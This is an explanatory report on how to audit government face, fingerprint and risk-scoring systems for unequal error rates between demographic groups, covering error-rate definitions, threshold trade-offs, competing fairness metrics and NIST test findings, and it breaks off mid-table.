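# Auditing Government AI Systems for Unequal Error Rates: Lessons from Large Biometric Evaluations

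## How automated matching and scoring systems make mistakes

Governments use automated systems to check travellers' faces against their passports, to search police records for a fingerprint, and to pick out benefit claims, tax returns and visa applications for closer scrutiny. Some of these systems recognise people and others rank them by risk, but all of them turn information about a person into a score and trigger an action when the score is high enough. They can single out someone they should have left alone or miss someone they should have found. If these errors affect one group more often than another, the system treats people unequally even when its overall accuracy is high. Researchers have measured these differences longest and at the largest scale in biometrics, the automated recognition of people from traits such as faces and fingerprints.

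### From a face to a decision

A biometric system starts with a sample, such as a photograph or a fingerprint scan. Software extracts the sample's distinctive and repeatable features and discards the rest, as described in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for testing these systems. The result is a template, a compact set of numbers that represents the image. A fingerprint template typically records minutiae, the points where ridges end or split. For faces, a neural network produces the numbers, and no single number corresponds to anything as simple as the width of a nose.

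A comparison program then takes two templates and returns a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold, the system declares a match. The system's owner chooses the threshold. In *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother (2026) describes that choice as a way of carrying out a policy.

Different algorithms do not score matches on a common scale. Grother reports the scores that four algorithms gave to two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One algorithm from 2024 returned 6,803.72 and one from 2025 returned 0.4118. Both scores indicated strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score as high. An algorithm from 2014 returned 2,521, which was worthless as evidence of a match because 48 per cent of pairs of different people would have reached that score. An auditor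 therefore cannot compare a threshold of 0.8 in one product with a threshold of 55 in another without counting the errors that each one produces.

### Four error rates

Verification, or 1:1 matching, checks whether two samples come from the same person, as when a border gate compares a traveller's face with a passport photo. It has two error rates:

- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that the system wrongly accepts. If it accepts 3 out of 10,000 such pairs, the FMR is 0.03 per cent.
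- The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of one person with themselves that the system wrongly rejects. If it rejects 80 out of 10,000, the FNMR is 0.8 per cent.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which cover online identity checks for US government services, require a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000 and a false non-match rate of at most 1 in 100. The false match limit is a hundred times stricter because a false match can let in an impostor, while an honest user who is wrongly rejected can often try again.

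Identification, or 1:N matching, searches one sample against a reference database of N stored images or templates. In live face recognition, where cameras scan passers-by, the police call this database a watchlist. A mated search looks for someone who is in the database, and a non-mated search looks for someone who is not. The distinction matters because the right answer to a non-mated search is nobody at all. Again there are two rates:

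- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of non-mated searches that return at least one candidate above the threshold. If 4 of 1,000 such searches return somebody, the FPIR is 0.4 per cent.
- The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of mated searches that return the right person. If 970 of 1,000 do, the TPIR is 97 per cent and the other 30 searches are misses.

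The FPIR counts searches, and one search contains as many comparisons as the database has entries. If each comparison with a stranger has the same small chance of a false match, independently of the others, then

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N ≈ N × FMR,

where the approximation holds as long as the result is small. An FMR of 1 in 100 million sounds negligible, but in a database of 180,000 faces it produces a false positive in about 1 search in 560. Real comparisons are not fully independent, so the formula is a guide and no substitute for a test.

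Some police searches use no threshold. The system returns a fixed number of the closest candidates, such as the top 20, for an officer to review. Every non-mated search therefore returns a full list of wrong people, and ISO/IEC note that the FPIR has no meaning for such a system.

The harm an error causes depends on the task. Someone whose phone fails to recognise them can usually try again, as Grother observed when NIST published its large study of demographic effects in December 2019. A false positive in a database search, however, puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny. A false match can also harm the person in front of the camera in some tasks, though it favours them in others. When an agency searches its records to stop people from registering twice, a false match means that an honest first-time applicant is turned away, as a Biometric Update article on the field's vocabulary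 explains.

### The trade-off

Raising an algorithm's threshold reduces false positives but increases misses. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from Britain's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, shows how large this trade-off can be. The laboratory tested the Cognitec software that British police use to search the Police National Database, running 3,513 mated and 3,914 non-mated searches against about 180,000 images. The table converts the report's percentages into counts per 1,000 searches.

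| Threshold | Misses per 1,000 mated searches | False positives per 1,000 non-mated searches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 removes about two-thirds of the misses and adds hardly any false positives. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 prevents 3 more misses per 1,000 mated searches but adds 195 more false positives per 1,000 non-mated searches. The right threshold depends on how the system is used. A police force looking for a missing child might accept many wrong candidates to avoid one miss, but a force that sends officers to stop people in the street should not.

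Fingerprint matching has the same trade-off, and NIST tests it with the same mated and non-mated searches. In one test, NIST used an algorithm to search pairs of index fingerprints against 1.6 million enrolled people. With the FPIR at or below 1 in 1,000, the algorithm missed the correct person in 4 of every 10,000 mated searches. Relaxing that limit to 5 in 1,000 halved the misses. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better algorithm or better images.

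### Risk scores have the same form

ISO/IEC define this trade-off for any "binary classification system", meaning any system that sorts cases into two classes. Fraud scoring fits the definition. Software combines recorded facts about a claim into a number, and the office investigates claims that score above a threshold. The software doesn't compare two samples, but it can still make both kinds of error by flagging an honest claimant or letting a fraudulent claim through. Tax-audit and visa-risk scores work the same way.

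A hypothetical benefits office receives 98,000 honest claims and 2,000 fraudulent ones. At a cut-off score of 80, its system flags 4,900 of the honest claims, a false positive rate of 5 per cent, and misses 800 of the fraudulent ones, or 40 per cent. Lowering the cut-off to 70 might catch 400 more fraudulent claims but also put another 5,000 honest people under investigation.

Some services already use matching and scoring systems together. NIST's identity guidelines recommend fraud checks alongside face comparison, such as whether a phone number has recently moved to a new user and how long an account has existed. They direct agencies that rely on these checks to review them periodically and adjust the thresholds. It is harder to establish whether a risk score was right than whether a face match was right. A tester knows who a volunteer is before the test begins, but an office usually learns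 whether a claim was fraudulent only if it chose to investigate, a problem known as selective labels.

### What national scale changes

Even a low error rate produces many errors when a government checks millions of people. Suppose a border agency makes 50 million checks a year on travellers who are not on its watchlist, with a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1 in 10,000. About 5,000 checks a year would wrongly match a traveller to the watchlist, even though that rate is a tenth of the 1 in 1,000 maximum that NIST's guidelines allow for database searches in identity checks.

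An error gap is a difference between groups in an error rate at the same threshold. It changes how wrong results are distributed among groups. Suppose a system produces 5,000 wrong results in 50 million checks, and one group accounts for 10 million of those checks. If error rates were equal, that group would receive 1,000 of the wrong results. If its rate were ten times everyone else's and the total stayed the same, it would receive about 3,570. The overall error rate is the same in both cases, so an audit that measures only that rate cannot detect the gap.

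In its 2019 study of 189 algorithms, NIST found that false positives in one-to-one matching were often 10 to 100 times as frequent for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. Algorithms have improved greatly since then, but some still have large gaps. Grother's 2026 talk includes a recent example. At one fixed threshold, the algorithm's false match rate among men aged 20 to 35 ranged from 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,550, depending on where the men were born.

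The number of false positives also grows with the size of the database. The British government's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test reports that police run around 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody images, roughly a hundred times as many as the laboratory used. By the formula above, a threshold that gives 2 false positives per 1,000 non-mated searches in the test would give one in roughly every five against the full database, if the images were of the same kind. Trained operators and investigating officers review every candidate, so most of these errors should go no further, but an error rate means little unless the database size, N, is reported with it.

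### Three kinds of test

Testers can run an algorithm on stored images, which ISO/IEC calls a technology evaluation. They can also stage a trial with volunteers (a scenario evaluation) or measure a system in live operation (an operational evaluation).

Stored images allow the largest tests. NIST's 2019 study used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, all from government databases. Testers can also run every algorithm on the same images and repeat the test when a new version appears. Such a test leaves out the camera, the lighting and the behaviour of the person being photographed. A scenario evaluation includes these by having volunteers use a prototype or mock-up of the real application, from image capture to final decision, but it involves far fewer people.

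Live operation involves real users and conditions, but nobody knows all the right answers. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, the Metropolitan Police's live face recognition produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were true. The ten false alerts are easy to count because an officer looked into each one. But the figures don't include wanted people who walk past the camera unrecognised, so a force can report an excellent record on alerts without knowing its TPIR.

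Testers can count missed matches by sending known people through the crowd. In 2022 volunteers walked past police cameras during five live deployments in London and Cardiff, scanning a barcode on their badges for each walk. The scans gave the testers a log of nearly 4,000 occasions on which the system should have recognised someone. The police kept the video, and the National Physical Laboratory replayed it through a different company's software for its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The replay counts as a technology evaluation, even though the footage came from real streets, because the algorithm worked on stored samples.

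Results also varied between test days. With the same software and the same threshold, the true positive identification rate was 84 per cent on one day in Oxford Street and 93 per cent on another at Piccadilly Circus, a slightly wider spread than the one between demographic groups. Part of that spread may reflect who took part, since the mix of volunteers changed from day to day. All five days were bright and sunny, and the organisers had asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the cameras. A winter evening with an ordinary crowd could give a different figure. NIST's guidelines ask identity-checking companies to have their algorithms independently tested at regular intervals, including for performance across demographic groups, and to assess the system under conditions substantially similar to those in which their own users will encounter it.

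## Ways to measure a gap in error rates between groups

An auditor who has measured each group's error rate at the same threshold can state the gap as a difference or as a ratio. If a face matcher's false match rate is 1 per cent for one group and 3 per cent for another, the gap is 2 percentage points or a factor of 3. This example comes from the international standard on the subject, *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (ISO/IEC, 2024).

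An outcome gap is a difference in what happens to people, and it can exist without an error gap. Suppose a search system has the same false positive identification rate (FPIR), 1 in 1,000, for two groups of equal size, but officers run 50,000 non-mated searches on one group and 10,000 on the other. About 50 searches in the first group and 10 in the second will return the wrong person. Conversely, an error gap need not lead to an outcome gap if human reviewers catch every wrong candidate. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face recognition by March 2026, mostly of Black people. Nobody can calculate a false positive rate from these outcomes without knowing how many searches the police ran, and matching errors are only one cause of such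 arrests.

"Differential performance" has had two meanings in biometric testing. John Howard, Yevgeniy Sirotin and Arun Vemury, who work on biometric testing for the US Department of Homeland Security, introduced the term for a difference between groups in the distribution of similarity scores. They also introduced "differential outcomes" for a difference in false match or false non-match rates at a chosen threshold, so "outcomes" does not refer to consequences such as arrests or refused claims. The survey *Demographic Bias in Biometrics* (2020) sets out both definitions. The 2024 standard then used "differential performance" for differences in error rates and gave score differences a separate name.

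Some researchers prefer to compare groups' scores rather than their error rates. *Fairness Index Measures to Evaluate Bias in Biometric Recognition* (2023) argues that scores draw on the entire sample and describe the algorithm itself, regardless of how its owner has tuned it. But a score difference may affect nobody. If genuine pairs score 10 on average in one group and 5 in another, and nearly all of them clear a threshold of 3, the system accepts almost everyone in both groups. Experts quoted in *Demographic Fairness in Biometric Systems* (2021) make the same point. *Sum of Group Error Differences* (2024) also objects that a real system needs a threshold to operate.

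Averaging over all thresholds can reverse a comparison. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026) compared two face matchers by the area under the ROC curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds, and FaceNet scored higher than ArcFace, 0.985 to 0.979. At a strict threshold, with a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, ArcFace accepted more genuine pairs in every resample of the data. Government systems run at strict thresholds, so an audit should start with the error rates at those thresholds. Score distributions are still useful to an agency that expects to change its threshold later.

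### One threshold for everyone

Many published tests find the best threshold for each group separately and then compare the groups' accuracy. This can make a large gap disappear.

Suppose a hypothetical matcher's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10. In group A, pairs of images score 20 on average when they show different people and 80 when they show the same person. In group B, the averages are 30 and 90. The averages are 60 points apart in both groups, so the matcher separates the two kinds of pair equally well in each. A tester who sets the threshold at 50 for group A and 60 for group B will find about 14 false matches and 14 misses per 10,000 comparisons of each kind in both groups, and will report no gap in error rates.

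If the same matcher uses a single threshold of 55 for both groups, group A has about 2 false matches per 10,000 comparisons and group B has 62, a ratio of 27. Misses show the opposite pattern, with 62 in group A and 2 in group B. The separate thresholds had cancelled the ten-point shift that causes this gap.

Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, call results from separate thresholds for each group "overly optimistic" and strongly discourage their use. They note that most papers still measure fairness this way, and they report such results themselves so that readers can compare their system with older work. The ISO/IEC standard recommends the same threshold for all groups. An agency could in principle use separate thresholds in live operation, but it would have to know or guess each person's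 group before the comparison, and treating people differently by group raises other problems. An auditor should test with the thresholds the agency actually uses.

### Six ways to summarise many rates

With two groups, the difference and the ratio describe the gap completely. With more groups, people want a summary measure, and researchers have proposed many. In the formulas below, e is a group's error rate, K is the number of groups, A is the arithmetic mean of the K rates, and M is their geometric mean, the K-th root of their product.

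The National Physical Laboratory measured the FPIR of police face search software for men and women of three ethnic groups, and its results are a good test case. The six rates were 3.0, 5.3, 9.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.0 per cent. The printed 0.0 could mean no errors, or it could be a rounded 0.01 or 0.04, so the table gives each measure under all three readings.

| Measure | Formula | Last rate 0.00% | Last rate 0.01% | Last rate 0.04% |
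|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minus lowest | max e − min e | 9.9 points | 9.89 points | 9.86 points |
| Highest over lowest | max e / min e | undefined | 990 | 247.5 |
| Highest over arithmetic mean | max e / A | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Highest over geometric mean | max e / M | undefined | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| Mean absolute log ratio | average of abs(log10(e / M)) | undefined | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Gini coefficient | sum of abs(e_i − e_j) over all i and j, divided by 2K²A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
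| Gini, small-sample correction | Gini × K / (K − 1) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The difference between two groups' error rates is the easiest measure to convert into a number of people affected. A gap of 9.9 percentage points means 99 more false positives for every 1,000 non-mated searches. The difference works badly for very small rates. If one group's false match rate is 1 in 10,000 and another's is 1 in a million, the difference is about a hundredth of a percentage point, although the first group's risk is a hundred times as high.

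The ratio of the highest error rate to the lowest immediately shows that hundredfold risk, so it suits false matches. However, a small change in the lowest rate can change the ratio greatly. In the police example, it jumps from 247.5 to 990 because of a rounding difference of 3 searches in 10,000 in the group with the lowest rate. If that group has no errors, the ratio is undefined. The ratio also ignores the other four groups, whose rates could all be near the highest or the lowest without changing it.

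Another measure divides the worst group's error rate by the arithmetic mean of all the groups' rates. This ratio is defined whenever any group has an error, but it cannot exceed the number of groups because the worst group's rate is included in the mean. With two groups, its maximum is 2, even if one group has every error. A score of 3.2 from six groups is therefore not comparable to a score of 1.9 from two, which is much closer to its maximum.

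In a geometric mean, a group at ten times the typical rate and a group at a tenth of it balance out. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, prefer it to the lowest rate as a denominator because it includes every group and is less sensitive to one very low rate. In the table, for example, the ratio using the geometric mean rises only from 12.5 to 15.7, while the simple ratio quadruples. If any group's rate is zero, however, the geometric mean is also zero and the ratio is undefined.

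NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the running results of the agency's face recognition tests, reports all of these ratios and adds the mean absolute log ratio, which measures how far the groups' error rates typically are from their geometric mean. A value of 0 means the rates are equal, and 0.3 means a typical group's rate differs from the mean by a factor of two. The 0.83 in the table corresponds to a factor of nearly seven. Unlike a ratio of extremes, this measure changes when any group's rate changes.

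Economists have used the Gini coefficient for a century to measure income inequality. Applied to error rates, it is the average difference between two groups' rates divided by twice the mean rate. It is 0 when all groups have the same rate, and it can still be calculated when some groups have a rate of zero. If one of K groups has all the errors, the plain version reaches only (K − 1)/K, or 0.83 for six groups, so the corrected version multiplies by K/(K − 1) to raise the maximum to 1. Öztürk and colleagues use the plain formula, and Linghu and colleagues use the corrected one. With six groups, a plain score of 0.60 and a corrected score of 0.72 may come from identical systems.

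None of these summaries shows which group does worst. Swapping the 9.9 and the 0.0 would leave every number in the table unchanged. So NIST also reports ratios for named groups, such as the false match rate for people born in East Africa divided by the rate for people born in Eastern Europe.

### Scores that combine both kinds of error

A system's gap in false matches can differ from its gap in misses, and three scores combine the two. Each score uses a weight, α, between 0 and 1, to set how much the false match gap counts.

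- The Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR), which researchers at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland proposed in *Fairness in Biometrics* (2020), is 1 − [α × (highest FMR − lowest FMR) + (1 − α) × (highest FNMR − lowest FNMR)]. A score of 1 means equal rates.
- The Inequity Rate, from NIST in 2021, is (highest FMR / lowest FMR)^α × (highest FNMR / lowest FNMR)^(1 − α). Equality again gives 1, but inequality pushes the score up, with no limit.
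- The Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE) is α × (Gini of the FMRs) + (1 − α) × (Gini of the FNMRs), using the corrected Gini. Equality gives 0.

*Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Howard, Laird and colleagues, 2022) introduced GARBE after testing the two older scores on real data. The data were the error rates of 126 algorithms for eight demographic groups, copied by hand from an annex to NIST's 2019 study. For one sample algorithm, the FNMR ranged from 1.29 to 6.54 per cent across the groups, and the FMR from 0.001 to about 0.05 per cent.

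With α at 0.5, the Fairness Discrepancy Rate for those figures is 0.97, where 1 is perfect, although one group has fifty times the false match rate of another. The false match gap is so small in absolute terms that it accounts for less than 1 per cent of the deduction. Howard and colleagues found the same across the whole data set, where more than 95 per cent of scores fell between 0.9 and 1 and false matches carried equal weight only when α was above 0.99. Setting α to 0.5 therefore measures almost only misses, even though it gives both errors the same nominal weight.

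The Inequity Rate for the same sample algorithm is about 16. Because it multiplies ratios, it does reflect the fiftyfold gap, but it has no upper limit and can't be calculated when a group's error rate is zero. With α at 0.5, the 126 algorithms scored between 2.4 and 26.4. GARBE can be calculated with zero error rates and stays between 0 and 1. The algorithms' GARBE scores ranged from 0.165 to 0.618.

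GARBE therefore has the best mathematical properties of the three, but it still leaves out information an agency needs. In the bell-curve example above, GARBE is 0.93 whatever the value of α. That correctly indicates extreme inequality, but it doesn't show that one group gets the false matches and the other gets the misses, which are very different harms in a police search. Choosing α also means judging how much each harm matters, and readers can't see that judgement from the composite score alone.

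Software can also easily get a perfect fairness score by rejecting every pair of faces, which gives every group an FNMR of 100 per cent and an FMR of zero. Howard and colleagues therefore plot fairness against accuracy and discard any algorithm that another one beats on both. Nine of the 126 algorithms remained. The most accurate of these missed 0.22 per cent of genuine pairs and had a GARBE of 0.54. Another missed 0.38 per cent but had a GARBE of 0.37, and no formula can determine which of the two is the better purchase.

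### When the measures disagree

Öztürk and colleagues encountered this problem with multimodal language models, general AI systems that accept pictures as well as text. They had each model score pairs of faces from 0 to 100 for how likely the two were to be the same person, then compared false match rates across four ethnic groups. They set the threshold where false matches and misses were equally common overall. FaceLLM-8B, a model specialised in faces, was wrong about 5 per cent of the time and had the smallest difference between groups, 2 percentage points. Qwen2-VL-2B was wrong about a third of the time, but its Gini was 0.059 against FaceLLM's 0.092, which made it the fairer system by that measure. Its error rates were so high for every group that the differences between groups were small by comparison. At stricter thresholds, the ratios often became undefined as some groups' rates fell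 towards zero.

*When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems*, by the testing company Fime and academic partners, is the broadest comparison so far, evaluating 19 metrics under varied real-world conditions. It concludes that the metrics can lead to different verdicts and that the right metric depends on the type of bias. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, draws the lesson that no single metric is reliable for this purpose. This matters most for certification, which was already the goal of Sanon, Di Manno and colleagues in *Biases evaluation for biometric system certification*. A certifier has to pass or fail a system, and a vendor allowed to choose the metric could pick one that its system passes.

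*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Alsayed built an index of disagreement between metrics, where 0 means full agreement, and reported values of about 1.1 for one face recognition model. The test grouped people by the first letter of their names (A to F, G to L and so on), so the results are not evidence about ethnicity or sex. The index also looks doubtful. In Alsayed's table of representative results, accuracy falls steadily from the first group to the last while both error rates rise, so the last group does worst on all three metrics. For those figures, the formula gives about 0.9 if high accuracy and high error are treated as the same direction, and about 0.02 if the accuracy scale is reversed. Much of the reported disagreement may therefore come from not reversing the accuracy scale.

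### Choosing the groups

Every measure above takes the groups as given, but the choice of groups can matter more than the formula. In a small example from Howard and colleagues, three groups with 5, 5 and 10 errors have a corrected Gini of 0.25. Merging the first two gives two groups with 10 errors each, and the Gini falls to 0.

The police figures show the effect of merging men and women. The rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men. An audit by ethnicity alone, with equal numbers of men and women, would have reported about 5.2 per cent for Black people, 4.2 per cent for Asian people and 0.05 per cent for white people. The plain Gini would have dropped from 0.60 to 0.36. More importantly, readers would not have known that Black women faced about 25 times the risk of Black men.

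Other combinations of traits can show even larger gaps. *Towards Fair Face Verification* (2023) used a public set of photographs called Racial Faces in the Wild. Overall accuracy was only 3.51 per cent lower for African than for Caucasian faces, but the rate at which systems recognised genuine pairs was 11.25 per cent lower. For African women over 60, a measure of unequal error was 39.89 per cent above the highest Caucasian rate. The gaps may differ in size in an ordinary passport queue, because the data set deliberately uses the most similar-looking pairs of strangers within each ethnic group. The pattern is still a reason to look at combinations, although doing so multiplies the number of groups. NIST's five regions, five age bands and two sexes make 50 groups, and smaller groups yield less certain error rates and more rates of zero.

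No way of sorting people into groups is neutral. Self-declared ethnicity is closest to how people see themselves and to what discrimination law protects, but its categories are broad and vary by country. "Asian" usually suggests South Asia in Britain and often East Asia in the United States, so a result for "Asian faces" in one country may not apply in the other. NIST's current tables use region of birth, which official papers often record and nobody has to guess. But region of birth is not very informative about the children of migrants, since a Londoner with Nigerian parents counts as born in Europe. Police officers assigned the labels on the mugshots behind the figures that Howard and colleagues analysed.

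Skin tone can be measured on a continuous scale, and it directly affects whether a camera exposes a face properly. But it is a poor stand-in for ethnicity, because people with equally dark skin can have very different facial features. Auditors who use it should measure the person's skin rather than the photograph, because lighting changes the reading in a photograph.

The ISO/IEC standard advises against inferring a person's group from the same image that the system will compare. If a lens distorts the width of a face, it can affect both the match and the inferred ethnicity, and the audit will then find a link between ethnicity and errors that the lens created. For sex, the standard accepts only self-report or DNA analysis. Researchers often use software to infer ethnicity anyway, because few collections of photographs include the ethnicity that people declared. *Reliable and Reproducible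 Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis* (Fournier-Montgieux, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2025) shows that the reliability of the audit then depends on the accuracy of the software's inferences. For example, if two groups of equal size have true error rates of 1 and 5 per cent, and the software puts a random fifth of each into the other, the audit will find rates of 1.8 and 4.2 per cent, and the ratio between them will fall from 5 to about 2.3.

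False matches are also difficult to compare between groups because each one involves two people. NIST compares strangers of the same sex, age band and region of birth, who are the most likely to resemble each other. Howard and colleagues had only same-group rates to work with, and they ask testers to also publish rates for pairs from different groups. Same-group pairs suit a test of impostors at a border, because a man's stolen passport is more useful to another man of similar age and looks. A database search compares each person with everyone stored, and NIST warns that a gap in error rates will grow if the affected group is among both the people searched for and the people stored.

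### What to report instead of one number

The 2024 standard requires the tester to write a plan before the test starts. The plan must name the groups, the error rates, the measures of the gap, the size of gap that would matter, and the number of people the test needs. It must also explain how the tester will determine who belongs to which group. After the test, the tester must report any differences between the test conditions and those in which the system will operate. For an outside reader, the most useful rule is that the measure must be chosen in advance, because this prevents testers from trying several measures and publishing only the one with the most favorable result.

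ISO/IEC 19795-10 prescribes no single score. According to the contents list in the British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 19795-10* (2024), it describes the difference and the ratio for two groups. For more than two, it describes the Gini coefficient and the highest rate divided by the geometric mean. Composite scores appear only in a non-binding annex. Vemury and Howard (2022), in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, had already listed them as deprecated in the draft. The editors may have influenced the inclusion of the Gini coefficient in the main text. They were Sirotin and Howard, according to Biometric Update's *International standard for biometric bias measurement unanimously approved*, and both had worked on the paper that proposed GARBE, a Gini-based score. ISO/IEC set no limit on how large a gap is acceptable, but say regulators or buyers can specify one.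 A revision has been under way since January 2025, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI 19795-10*.

An auditor should publish each group's error rate at the threshold the agency uses, along with the number of errors and comparisons. False positives and misses should be in separate columns. Zeros should appear as counts, such as 0 out of 600, so that readers can judge how strongly they suggest a low error rate. Another column should count the people whose face or finger the system could not capture, since they may never reach the comparison and would then be missing from its error rates.

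The headline result should be a sentence about people. For the police software, it could be that, of every 1,000 searches for someone not in the database, about 99 returned a wrong candidate if the person was a Black woman, 4 if a Black man, and 1 or fewer if a white man or woman. An official can decide from those figures whether the system is fit to use, while a Gini coefficient of 0.60 provides very little basis for that decision. A summary measure can follow, alongside its formula, for readers who want to rank many products.

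## Why false matches and missed matches differ between groups

A face recognition system can differ between groups in how often it mistakes one person for another (a false match) and how often it fails to recognise a genuine user (a missed match). These two gaps usually have different causes. False match gaps come mostly from the algorithm, so a better camera won't remove them. Missed match gaps come largely from the photographs, and an agency can sometimes shrink them by changing the lighting or the height of the camera. If an audit reports only that accuracy is lower for some group, the agency can't tell whether to replace the algorithm or improve the photographs.

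### Similar faces and poor photographs

NIST attributes most false matches to anatomical similarity between two strangers' faces, and finds them even in pristine images. With many algorithms, pairs of strangers from one group tend to score higher than pairs from another. This shift causes the gap in the bell-curve example above.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a guide to the agency's results for database searches, gives two reasons for these shifted scores. Developers did not train the algorithms on diverse faces, and they did not train them to equalise false positive rates. A neural network learns from the faces in its training data which features distinguish one person from another. If few of those faces are West African, the network has little data for learning to tell West Africans apart.

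A system misses a match when two pictures of the same person differ too much. Underexposure hides detail in dark skin, and overexposure washes out fair skin. A camera at a fixed height photographs very tall people from below and very short people from above, which makes their photos less similar to a passport portrait taken at eye level. Skin tone and height vary between groups, so a badly adjusted camera can create a gap in missed-match rates that the algorithm would not have produced on good images.

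Algorithms also miss matches because faces change with age. Grother reports a test in which a Clearview AI algorithm dated February 2024 searched a database of 1.6 million people. Among people first photographed as young teenagers and searched ten years later, it missed 15.5 per cent of females and 22.3 per cent of males. It was most accurate for people enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60. Photographing young people more often can prevent this kind of miss, but a better camera cannot.

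Bad images can also produce false matches, so the division of causes is not perfect. Grother's examples include a picture of only 32 by 24 pixels that got a high match score against a different person, and both error rates rose as heads turned away from the camera. Critics have faulted NIST for testing on unrealistically good photographs. NIST answers that gaps in false matches appear even without any loss of image quality, and that poor photographs may widen or narrow them depending on the algorithm. This reply is sound for false matches but weaker for missed matches, which do depend on image quality, and NIST acknowledges that it doesn't have images with every possible defect.

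Photographs that software scores as poor quality do not always fail to match, according to tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency described in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026). An auditor therefore has to count each group's missed matches rather than infer them from its average image quality.

### NIST's 2019 study

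*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) was the first large-scale study to separate group differences in false matches from those in missed matches. It tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on more than 18 million images from four US government collections: police mugshots, photographs from applications for immigration benefits, visa photographs, and pictures of travellers at the border. The first three collections mostly met the standards for portrait photography, but the border pictures did not, because officials took them with limited time and in poor surroundings.

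The mugshots came with race labels. For the other collections NIST had only country of birth, so it used 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, grouped into seven regions. One annex covers about 195 billion comparisons between photographs of 696,288 people. In that analysis, NIST used the same threshold for every pair of countries. For each algorithm, this was the threshold that had produced a false match rate (FMR) of 3 in 100,000 in a separate mugshot test.

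False positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. With the good application photographs, rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. With the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Women had higher rates than men across algorithms and collections, but this gap was smaller than the one by race. Children and the oldest adults also had higher rates.

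Missed match rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than 3, and which groups had the highest rates depended on the photographs. With mugshots, rates were highest for Asian people and American Indians and lowest for white and African American people. With border photographs, rates were generally highest for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people. Grother and colleagues attribute this difference to image quality, because police take mugshots with equipment and lighting standardised to work for all races.

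This comparison is good evidence that photography causes missed matches, although it isn't a controlled experiment because the two collections contain different people. But Asian people and American Indians had more misses even in the well-lit mugshots, so some of the gap in missed matches must have had another cause.

### Why NIST compares people who look alike

In an annex to its study, NIST (2019) restricted pairs of strangers to people of the same sex, origin and age group, adding one restriction at a time. It noted that even the most closely matched pairs could still differ in height or hair colour.

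Testing on random pairs of people would hide the differences in false match rates between groups. In Grother's chart of men aged 20 to 35, the false match rates of an algorithm from the company Innovatrics ranged from 1 in 24,000 for pairs of Polish men to 1 in 1,550 for pairs of Ghanaian men. When a Polish man was compared with a Ghanaian man, the algorithm produced a false match at most about once in a million comparisons.

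Suppose a tester applies these rates to random pairs from a sample that is 95 per cent Polish and 5 per cent Ghanaian. A Polish man is compared mostly with other Poles, and his average false match rate is about 1 in 25,000. A Ghanaian man is also compared mostly with Poles, whom the algorithm rarely mistakes for him, so his average rate is about 1 in 30,000. The tester would report that Ghanaian men have slightly fewer false matches, although the algorithm confuses two Ghanaians 15 times as often as two Poles.

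Restricting the pairs to people in the same group leaves out false matches between groups. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a technical note from June 2022, mentions significant numbers of false matches between males and females aged 12 to 20. The groups are also broad, so a rate for West Africa can conceal differences within the region. According to NIST's guide, Nigeria alone contains the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and many other peoples, and NIST has no data on ethnicity at that level.

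### The gaps in recent algorithms

False match gaps between groups remain large. In 2022, NIST described missed match gaps in cooperative photographs as small and false match gaps as "massive". In its December 2025 guide, NIST still ranks false match gaps as the larger of the two. Singal (2026) reported in September, in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, that the leading companies in NIST's one-to-one tests keep changing but the disparities between groups have persisted.

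The table gives three examples from Grother's June 2026 talk. The first is one-to-one matching, and the other two are database searches. For the searches, NIST set each algorithm's threshold to give a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of about 1 in 500 for East European women. The search rates are approximate because the talk plots them on a logarithmic scale.

| Algorithm | Group with a low rate | Group with a high rate | Ratio |
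|---|---|---|---|
| Innovatrics, March 2023 (1:1) | Polish men aged 20 to 35: 1 in 16,000 | Nigerian women over 65: 1 in 72 | 222 |
| First search algorithm (1:N) | East European men: 1 in 1,300 | East Asian women: 1 in 16 | 81 |
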